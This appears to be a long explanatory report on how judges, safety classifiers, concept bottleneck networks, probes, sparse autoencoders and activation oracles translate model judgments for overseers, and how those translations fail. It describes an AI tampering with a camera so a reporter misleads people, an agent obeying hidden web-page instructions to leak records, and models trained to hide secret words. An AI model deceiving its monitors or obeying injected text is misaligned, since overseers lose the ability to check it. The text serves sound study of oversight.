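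Judges agree more easily when a scale has fewer points. *PersistBench* (2026) had three models grade 30 samples for misuse of a user's stored personal information and for flattery. All three gave the same score 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13% of the time on a ten-point scale. Chance explains some of that difference, since three judges picking scores at random would all agree 4% of the time with five points and 1% with ten. Even with five points and a shared rubric, the models did not all agree on most samples.

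Keeping the mean of a judge's score distribution may matter more than choosing the best scale. When Liu and colleagues combined six small judges using only each judge's most likely score, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.263. Adding the means raised it to 0.367. Adding other summaries of the distributions raised it to 0.378, but this last increase could be due to chance.

More judges are a poor substitute for more detail because judges tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between the six judges' errors averaged 0.78. If errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging m judges leaves a share of that variance equal to

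ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

Averaging six judges instead of using one removes only about 19% of the variance. If the judges' errors were unrelated, it would remove about 83%.

An overseer can't always get the full distribution. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that one commercial service reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, which could omit part of a distribution over 100 scores. For a yes-or-no verdict, the paper divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result is much more detailed than the verdict, but it leaves out any probability the model assigned to other replies. A judge with 6% on "yes", 4% on "no" and 90% on other replies would get the same 0.60 as one with 60% on "yes" and 40% on "no".

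### Three lists of harms

Rubric scores have an order, but policy categories such as "hate", "violence" and "fraud" don't. Safety classifiers, which check messages to and from AI systems, use lists of such categories, and developers disagree about what belongs on them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list of 12 hazards called AILuminate. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that several leading laboratories use the consortium's work as a reference, but many organizations keep their own definitions.

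*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 AILuminate hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few training examples. OpenAI's moderation tool has 13 categories, all listed in Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI Moderation*. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose default policy has 27 categories in eight groups.

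| List | How it divides harms | What it includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seven merged categories | Hate shares a category with defamation, and violence with weapons | Leaves out elections and disinformation |
| OpenAI's 13 categories | Hate and harassment are separate, and each has a subcategory for threats | Has no category for defamation or privacy |
| SingGuard's 27 categories | Eight broad groups contain more than 80 finer types of risk | Includes politically sensitive content and animal abuse |

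A false accusation of theft would therefore count as an attack on a person under the first list, but might not count at all under the second. Merging categories also loses detail. If a company logs 200 messages under the category that combines violence and weapons, nobody can tell from the log how many were about weapons.

### One threat, several labels

The invented message "People like you get slashed around here" fits a category on each list, but that category leaves out several things a moderator would want to know.

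One thing lost is severity. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the interface for its Gemini models rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks it on that basis. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" might receive a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes a worse injury. "Medium" could therefore mean a possible insult or a possible threat to kill. Under the earlier rule for setting cut points, insults and threats should have different thresholds. If missing a real threat is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless message, the company should block at 10%. If missing an insult is only as bad as a wrongful block, it should block only at 50%. Google Cloud's *SafetySetting* lets developers apply the threshold to severity instead, but probability is the default.

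Context is missing too. The message could be a real threat, a line from a novel or a victim's account of what an attacker said. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains its classifier on safe texts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, which should help it separate these cases. But if the classifier receives only the message, its exact scores can't show who sent it to whom. A moderator who can read the conversation has information that more precise scores wouldn't provide.

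Finally, the categories overlap. "People like you" might refer to an ethnic group, which would make the message a hateful threat, or to one annoying neighbor, which would make it threatening harassment. Suppose a classifier gives these categories scores of 0.40 and 0.45, and the company flags anything above 0.50, so the message passes. If the scores are calibrated, the chance that the message is a threat of either kind is 85% if the two readings exclude each other, but only 45% if every hateful threat also counts as harassment. The two scores don't show which is true. A single category for all threats could have caught the message, so splitting a policy into finer categories can let more harm through unless someone also sets a cut point for the total.

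Developers may not know the score at which a moderation tool flags content. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged an image for violence with a score of only 0.35.

Performance also differs between categories. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each category on text: 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment, 0.790 for hate, 0.711 for hateful threats and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Random ranking also scores lower on rarer categories, so these figures don't prove that the model is worse at recognizing threats. Still, an overseer would learn little about the threat categories from an average over all categories.

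### Translating between policies

If two companies use different category lists, a conversion table may not be enough to match their labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tried to combine nine safety datasets and found that they used different names for the same violation, and that some recorded only "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers aligned the categories and reduced them to 15. But they concluded that converting the old labels directly would introduce mismatches and noise, so they had three language models reread every example and vote on new labels. An auditor who has only the two companies' labels could not do this, because relabeling requires the original examples.

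*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that more detailed lists of categories risk inconsistent boundaries between them. *AgentDoG* (2026), which covers AI agents that act on a user's behalf, argues that many lists mix different kinds of description. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and emails a customer's records to a stranger, one reviewer might file this under "malicious instructions" and another under "privacy", and both would be right. The paper proposes separate labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that resulted. Reviewers could then record both the hidden instructions and the privacy harm, and an auditor could count privacy harms regardless of their cause.

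### Do models use "none of these"?

A designer who knows that a list is incomplete can add an "other" option, or let the model defer to a person or a stronger model. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models use these options. It studied four small models (about four billion parameters each) that choose from a fixed list, typically to route requests to the right service.

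Each model saw questions with 15 ordinary categories and "Other". In one version of each question, the correct category was on the list. In another, the researchers replaced it with an unrelated category, so "Other" became correct. They also defined "Other" in two equivalent ways, either by naming every category it covered or by saying it covered everything not on the list. A reliable model should get all four versions right. The models did so on 18% to 81% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

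The models often failed on questions they could otherwise classify correctly. A model called Intern correctly classified 329 of 500 questions when it could choose from the full set of categories. When "Other" was defined as everything not on the list, Intern classified 97.9% of those 329 correctly if the right category was listed, but only 23.1% if the right answer was "Other". One question asked how far Denver is from Aspen. When the researchers replaced "distance" with "mountain" in the list, Intern chose "Other" under one definition of "Other" and "mountain" under an equivalent definition.

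Telling a model the correct category did not always help. On the same dataset, a model called JevK5 made no mistakes when it was told the correct category and that category was on the list. When it was told a correct category that wasn't on the list, it chose "Other" 71% of the time under one definition and 15% under the other.

The models were worse at deciding when to defer to a slower system. The researchers gave them estimates of how well a fast and a slow system would answer, the extra cost of the slow one, and a weight for that cost. For example, if the fast system's quality is 0.70, the slow one's is 0.90 and the extra cost is 0.10, the slow system scores 0.80 after subtracting the weighted cost at a weight of 1, which favors deferring, but only 0.60 at a weight of 3, which does not. None of the four models chose correctly under both weights for any question. When the researchers did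 the arithmetic in advance, two models chose correctly every time.

This suggests letting the model classify and having ordinary software apply the rule. Xie and colleagues had Intern choose from the full set of categories, then used a fixed table to convert its choice to an option on the list or to "Other". Intern was right in both versions for 65.8% of questions, compared with 21.0% when it chose directly. But its classification errors now sent 22.8% of questions to "Other" unnecessarily. The method also requires a full set of categories, so it can't help with a case that nobody anticipated.

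Larger models may do better, and the best of the four was already fairly reliable on some datasets. But a low count of "other" isn't proof that a list covers everything, because a model that forces unfamiliar cases into familiar categories could produce the same count.

### What a regulator can learn from moderation labels

The European Union uses categories to oversee content moderation on a very large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires every hosting service, including small platforms, to give users a reason when it removes or restricts a post. Under Article 24, online platforms, except small ones, must also send these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. Each record lists the type of restriction, the law or platform rule behind it, a broad category such as violence, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. It doesn't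 include the post or the classifier's score.

A regulator can use this to count restrictions by category, compare how much platforms rely on automated decisions and see how long they take to act. If removals for violence double on one platform the day after it updates its classifier, the regulator has a reason to ask why.

But the regulator can't tell from the records whether those removals were right. They might reflect a rise in violent posts, a lower cut point, or a decision to file threats under violence instead of hateful speech. Comparisons between platforms have the same weakness, because each platform decides how to apply the categories to its own posts. The database also contains only restrictions, so it has no record of a threat that a classifier missed and that stayed up.

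The Act also requires all but small platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation (Article 15), and it lets regulators demand data from the largest platforms to check whether they comply (Article 40). A regulator could use that power to obtain a random sample of 400 removed posts and have people review them. If 10% of the removals were wrong, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. To find missed threats, the regulator would need a sample of posts that stayed up. Most of these would be harmless, so it should also ask for the exact scores and sample more heavily just below the cut point, while still checking some posts with very low scores in case the classifier scored some threats that low.

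## What if the model's concepts match no human category?

Moderators can argue over whether a threat is violence or harassment because they understand both words. A model may also sort its inputs by something people have no word for. Its developers can still put a human label on the result, but the label may leave out part of the model's judgment, and the model's score may carry information that the label doesn't cover.

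### Human concepts, machine concepts and their overlap

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some concepts belonging only to people and some only to machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, may have used a machine-only concept when it played move 37 of their second game, which surprised top players. It may have recognized a general pattern on the board that people had missed, but nobody has yet worked out what the pattern was.

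Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ on careful inspection. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". It matched human labels reasonably well on a standard dataset. But if it mostly responds to positive words, it would be high for "I so wanted to love this film", which a person reads as disappointment. Hewitt and colleagues suggest inventing new words for machine concepts, partly to remind researchers of such differences. They assume the differences rather than prove them, so the size of the overlap is still unknown.

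### Why more steps do not help

A finer scale recovers detail only about the concept it measures. Suppose a developer on the invented ward finds a pattern of activations that correlates at 0.6 with the severity of a patient's infection, and the screen labels it "severity of infection". If the two have a joint normal distribution, a patient's exact severity accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in the pattern. A scale with three well-placed levels captures 81% of that, or 29% of the total variation, and one with nine levels captures 35% of the total. Replacing three levels with an infinitely fine scale gains only seven percentage points. No severity scale can capture the other 64%, because it is unrelated to how severe the infection is.

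The knee grade had the same problem, since finer grades would still have missed whatever the pain network detected in the X-rays. The ward would need a new category, but someone would first have to find out what the rest of the pattern tracks.

### A diamond in a guarded vault

Asking the model itself to translate may fail, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might make the footage look good by tampering with the camera.

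If the predictor correctly computes that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone has tampered with it, the tampering must appear somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a second output that reads those calculations and answers questions in plain language. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, a direct translator, converts what the predictor computed about the room into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

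| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the footage and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, and the reporters agree on both. An overseer could check 10,000 such cases without learning which reporter training had produced. If the developers included the third case and labeled it by watching the footage, they would mark "yes" as correct and reward the human simulator.

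The translation can be easy or hard. In an easy case, a person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor records what is at every point in space. Software could then search those points for the diamond and convert its position into the human answer. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding how a model's concepts correspond to ours. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's calculations are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human concepts and may have no short explanation.

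In 2011, Peter de Blanc described a related problem with an agent's own goals. Suppose a designer defines an agent's goal in terms of one model of the world, and the agent then adopts a better model in which those terms don't appear. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He proposed translating the goal by using the mapping between the two models that best preserves how actions lead from one state to another.

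Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to make training favor the direct translator, and looked for a case that would defeat each one:

- A person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the footage truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead imitate a viewer who checks for every trick that people can think of, and it would still miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands.
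- Training could penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows as the predictor's model gets larger or more foreign, and the human simulator doesn't, so translation could eventually become the more complicated option.
- Training could limit the reporter's computing time, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They considered this more promising, but could not show that the human simulator would always be slower.

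*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects each method it proposes because of a single plausible case in which the method would fail. Its argument therefore doesn't show that real systems usually learn the wrong reporter, but it does show that agreement with people on checkable cases can't guarantee that a category means the same thing in cases people can't check.

### Networks that must use human concepts

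Another approach is to make the model use human concepts from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built two-stage networks. The first stage scores an image on human concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and the second predicts the answer from those scores alone. If all information has to pass through named concepts, an overseer can read the reasons for an answer and correct any that are wrong.

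Koh and colleagues tested this on about 36,000 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The knee network had to predict arthritis severity from ten features that radiologists had scored. The bird network had to choose among 200 species using 112 attributes. The researchers trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's finished predictions. In joint training, both stages learn together, and the network minimizes

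error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

| Network | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0–3) | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using human concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knees, but it reduced accuracy by a few percentage points on the birds. The knee result is less surprising because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. If a network predicted pain instead, there would be no guarantee that these features were enough.

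Replacing just two of the knee network's concept scores with the radiologists' values also reduced its typical error, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In another test, the researchers pasted each bird species onto one type of background during training and then switched the backgrounds. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint network 48%, so human concepts made the joint network less dependent on the background.

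When Koh and colleagues set λ very low in the knee model, giving the network the correct concepts made its answers slightly worse. The second stage had evidently learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

### What "black wing: 0.73" can mean

Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common in its photographs and both have black wings. The true value of "black wing" is "yes" for every bird, so it can't help tell them apart. But if the first stage gives every crow a "black wing" score of 0.71 and every raven 0.73, the second stage can learn to answer "crow" below 0.72 and "raven" above it, and will always be right.

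Leakage occurs when a category's score carries information that isn't part of the category's meaning. For example, a network might use different "black wing" scores to distinguish species that all have black wings. An overseer who sees "black wing: 0.73" will think the network is fairly sure that the wing is black. Checking the concept's accuracy won't reveal the leakage, since every score is above 0.5 and every wing is black. If the overseer corrects the score to 1, the network loses the information that distinguished the species, and its choice between them becomes a guess.

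Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the first stage's concept scores improves the final answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also happens without joint training. They used handwritten digits but removed every 4 and 5. The first stage learned only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and was not trained on the final task, which was to classify each digit as odd or even. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so a classifier using only those values could not beat 50%. The second stage got 69% right using the first stage's concept scores.

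The scores worked because they reflect how close an image comes to counting as a 4 or a 5. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 1 does, so even a very low score for "is a 4" helps identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless concepts, defined by randomly dividing the data, leaked in the same way. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a concept matters to a decision just because its score predicts the outcome.

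In another test, the task was to determine whether at least two of three hidden quantities were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third quantity.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports an extreme case among networks trained on the bird photographs. One jointly trained network, with λ set to 0.01, identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 of the bird's attributes right in only 0.1%. That is a strict test, but a network that passed only yes-or-no concepts to its second stage met it in 68.0% of photographs. Someone who read the first network's concepts as its reasons would nearly always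 have read at least one false reason, even though the network usually identified the species correctly.

A category can therefore mislead an overseer in two ways. It can lose information, as "medium" does when it covers both 0.35 and 0.65. Its score can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, as when the score for "black wing" identifies a raven. A finer scale helps with the first problem but can make the second worse. Rounding 0.71 and 0.73 to 0.7 removes any hidden signal in the difference between them.

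### How much leaks?

The usual measure compares what a concept's score reveals about the answer with what the concept's true value reveals:

leakage = max(0, [I(score; answer) − I(true value; answer)] / H(answer))

I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another, and H is the number of bits needed to identify the answer. In the crow and raven example, the answer takes one bit. The score provides all of it and the true value provides none, so leakage is 1. Researchers then average leakage over all concepts.

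*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck network and 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs that represent each concept in a richer form. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so little leakage is expected. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

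Total leakage can also be large when the average is low. Suppose a network has 40 concepts, and each score leaks a different fortieth of the information needed to identify the answer. The average leakage is 0.025, but together the scores reveal the answer completely.

Results in *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) suggest that something like this happens in practice. One test used images from 158 object classes, labeled with only 40 concepts for parts. All the networks predicted these concepts with 98–99% accuracy.

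| What the final stage receives | Correct class |
|---|---|
| True concepts | about 12% |
| Predicted concepts as yes or no | 9–10% |
| Predicted concepts as scores or richer representations | 71–75% |
| No concepts required (standard network) | 77% |

The 40 concepts are too few to identify the classes, since even their true values give only 12% accuracy. The networks that reached 71–75% must have used the concept scores to carry a lot of other information, even though their concepts would look almost perfect on a screen.

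Alshami and colleagues also tested what networks trained on the bird photographs had learned to look for. The collection's attribute labels are noisy and vary between photographs of the same species, so Koh and colleagues, and later Havasi and colleagues, gave every bird of a species the attributes recorded for most birds of that species. A network trained on these labels could learn to look at the wing, or it could recognize the species and list the attributes that go with it. Both methods give the same answers on the training photographs. To distinguish them, Alshami and colleagues used artificial images in which a bird has one attribute its species normally lacks. The networks detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, worse than chance. They seem largely to have memorized each species' attributes, so when a network reports "black wing", it may partly mean that the bird looks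 like a crow.

In another test, Alshami and colleagues traced where in the image the evidence for each concept came from. For small object parts, only about 5% of it lay within the part. That figure depends on the tracing method, but it was low with all three methods they tried.

Mutual information is hard to estimate from limited data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure on artificial data with controlled leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a simpler check, in which an auditor keeps only concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer and measures how well their scores still predict it. In one of its examples, a model that classifies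 people as male or not encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". If age and sex are unrelated in the data, any ability to predict sex from the "young" score alone must come from leakage.

### Rounding, side channels and tolerated leakage

The most direct remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the second stage. This coarsening removes the decimals that carry hidden signals. Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in networks of this type. The remedy is incomplete, though, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still capture a lot about the data.

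It can also reduce accuracy, partly because networks usually predict each concept separately and can predict both fur and scales for the same animal. Havasi and colleagues made their network predict the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. With the full list of bird attributes, this network got every attribute right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%. Its accuracy nearly matched that of the leaky networks, without using leakage.

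The other reason is that the list may lack a concept the task needs, as with the 40 object parts. Better predictions of the listed concepts can't fix that. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no concepts that the network learns for itself and nobody has named. This restored the lost accuracy, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. Users can switch the side channel off to see what the network would answer from the named concepts alone. If the two answers differ, an overseer can tell that the human categories don't explain that case.

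The same design provides a completeness score, which is the information the named concepts carry about the answer divided by the information the concepts and the input carry together. The score is 1 when the input adds nothing once the concepts are known, and anything lower means the vocabulary has a gap. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that detects gaps case by case. When a user asks why the system chose one plan over another, it searches for an explanation in concepts the user has supplied. If it finds none, it can conclude that the list may be incomplete and ask for more. The paper warns that a system interpreting a person's instructions may fail to notice a gap, because it can settle on a wrong interpretation that fits the words it has.

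*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that predicting a concept accurately doesn't keep other information out of the concept's representation, and proposes training each representation to hold information about its own concept only. Alshami and colleagues tested a network of this kind. It classified 72% of the images correctly when the true concepts were enough to classify only 12%, so it can't have kept out most of the extra information.

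Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a network restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes controlling where the extra information goes, so that correcting a named concept still has the right effect. To do this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers the network gives when someone has supplied the true value of every named concept.

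The main example is a bird network with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed numbers. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a network designed not to leak, and the two predicted the named attributes about equally well. The first network's answers also improved when someone corrected its concepts. For each species, the two networks shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the second network trained from different random starts.

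This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that an overseer can trust the explanation. The five largest weights don't show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together, and much of the 26-point gain must come from information outside the 22 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that no network can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts. Still, the restricted network's answer follows from the concepts on the screen, even when it is wrong. A birdwatcher who wants the right name should prefer the leaky network, but an auditor who has to check why a hospital's model refused someone treatment may prefer the restricted one, or one with a side channel that can be switched off.

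### Will people and models converge on the same concepts?

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to be small. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out one reason in 2021, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, knowing how fast each gear turns is enough to predict what a machine will do, because the exact positions of a gear's atoms have almost no effect elsewhere. Any learner with limited capacity should therefore track the gear's speed and ignore its atoms' positions. If most of the world is like this, people and AI systems should arrive at many of the same concepts because those are the efficient ones.

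Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They used captioned pictures to test whether items that an image model places close together are also close together in a language model. The match was closer for more capable language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbors. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Two networks could also share a concept that no person has, so similarity between models doesn't show that their concepts match ours.

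Chess provides more direct evidence. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never studied human games, yet researchers found activations in it that correspond to human concepts such as king safety. That is hard to explain unless some chess concepts are useful to any strong player. But according to Hewitt and colleagues, other researchers found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to chess, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This evidence suggests that the model's concepts partly overlap with ours, and that people can learn some of those they lack.

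Koh and colleagues' standard networks, which had no concept labels in training, suggest the same. The researchers used a simple linear formula to predict the human concepts from these networks' activations. For the knees, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' scores, compared with 0.84 for networks trained on the concepts. For the birds, it got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for networks trained on the concepts. Human concepts were therefore partly present in the standard networks. The knee result only weakly supports convergence, though, because the network was learning to predict a grade that people had defined with those concepts.

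Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will close the gap between model and human concepts. Tiny changes to an input, such as one meaningless word in a prompt, can still change a model's response drastically in ways that people can't explain. They also expect the gap to widen as models surpass people, since a system that can do things no person can may rely on concepts no person has. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, however, better models of the same world should have more in common. Both views could be right about different subjects. Models may share our concepts for diamonds and gears but not for protein folding or a position in Go.

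Convergence would make the vault problem easier but wouldn't solve it. If the predictor has a compact concept of a diamond, the direct translator can be simple, so training that favors simple reporters is more likely to find it. But a reporter that imitates people would still match every answer they can check. Leakage can also occur through a familiar concept, as when the network used "black wing" to separate crows from ravens.

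## What can overseers learn from a model's internal representations?

If a model uses concepts that no category captures, an overseer could look for them in its activations. People can't read raw activations, so researchers build tools that turn them into a score, a label or a sentence. Each of these outputs is another translation that can be wrong, just as "medium" or "black wing" can, so each needs its own test. The tools matter more now because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models compute.

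| Method | What the overseer receives | Where human concepts come in | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen concept | Labels on the training examples | Accuracy on new labeled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Names that people or models give the features afterwards | Whether a name predicts when its feature is active |
| Activation oracle | An answer in plain language | The questions and answers used in training | Questions with known answers |
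| Natural language autoencoder | A written description | The summaries used at the start of training | Whether the activations can be rebuilt from the description |
| Neologism learning | A new word and the model's description of it | The examples that define the word | Whether the description has the same effect as the word |
| Discrete code | One symbol from a short list | Meanings that people assign afterwards | Statistical tests against known conditions |

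### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Suppose the developers of the invented ward's model want to know whether it represents infection. They collect its activations for 2,000 past patients, ask doctors which patients had an infection, and fit

P(infection) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For each new patient, the overseer receives a score such as 0.80. The developers can check the probe on patients they left out of the fitting, and can test its calibration like that of any other score.

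A probe is trained on human-labeled examples, so it can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labeled. It can also learn the wrong concept. If nearly every infected patient in the training data had a fever, the probe might track fever instead of infection, and its score would mislead the overseer about an infected patient without a fever. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it to compute the patient's risk.

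### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels during training. It approximates each list of activations as a sum

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed pattern that the network has learned and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current case. Training favors accurate sums in which nearly every f is zero. The overseer receives a short list of active features, such as the one that Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath named "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis".

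Human concepts return when someone names the features. Usually a language model reads the cases in which a feature is most active and proposes a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable. The usual check is whether the label predicts when the feature is active in other text.

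A label's score depends heavily on which text is used to test it. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and its label picks out 90% of those tokens but also 1% of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the label is right 94.5% of the time, but in ordinary text the feature is active on only about 8% of the tokens the label picks out. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic labeling, attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices about how to run the pipeline. An overseer therefore needs to know how a label was tested to interpret its score.

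### Which works better?

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a probe using a physics model's 256 activations predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925. No single sparse autoencoder feature passed the researchers' tests for that task. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had labels and could combine all 256 activations.

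A fairer comparison is between a classifier trained on raw activations and one trained on many features at once. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that classifiers using features did better when computing time was limited. When more computing time was available, the paper recommended adding a description of the monitoring task to the prompt and then probing the raw activations.

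Sparse autoencoder features may have outperformed ordinary probes partly because the probes were weak. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Features combined across many tokens appeared to have an advantage, but it shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens. An overseer who knows which concept to look for and has labeled examples should probably start with a probe, while sparse autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows what to look for.

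### Asking another model about the activations

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in plain language, and trained a language model to do it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models called activation oracles on a wider range of data and applied them to very different tasks.

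An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the other model:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own list of activations, v is the list from the model under examination, and ‖ ‖ denotes a list's overall size. The formula rescales v to the size of h. The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it had to answer questions about instructions given to a chatbot. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it had to predict the words before or after the activations.

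To test the oracle, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the input, so the oracle could not copy it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But a method that only manipulated the prompt did better than the oracle on one of the three types of secret they tested.

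In another experiment, models learned invented facts about people, such as Maria Silva's favorite food. The oracle then received activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for open models without oracle training. An oracle can therefore recover information missing from the text, but most of its answers were wrong. It also often answered when its confidence was low, because its training did not include expressing uncertainty.

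*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and invented details when pressed to be specific. It also found that many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that. On the invented ward, an oracle could recover "lactate, ninth decile" and conclude from general medical knowledge that the patient might have an infection. The answer could be right, but the doctor would not learn from it how the hospital's model had interpreted the lactate.

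*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training activation oracles on better conversations and on activations from several layers and tokens. The new data include text written by the model under examination and questions that are harder to answer by text inversion. According to the paper, these changes modestly reduced vagueness and invention.

Another risk is that an oracle copied from the examined model may inherit training that discourages it from naming something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts in oracles with extra training. It distinguishes between information present in an activation and information an oracle can put into words. If an oracle doesn't mention infection, the overseer can't conclude that the examined model has no representation of it.

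### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

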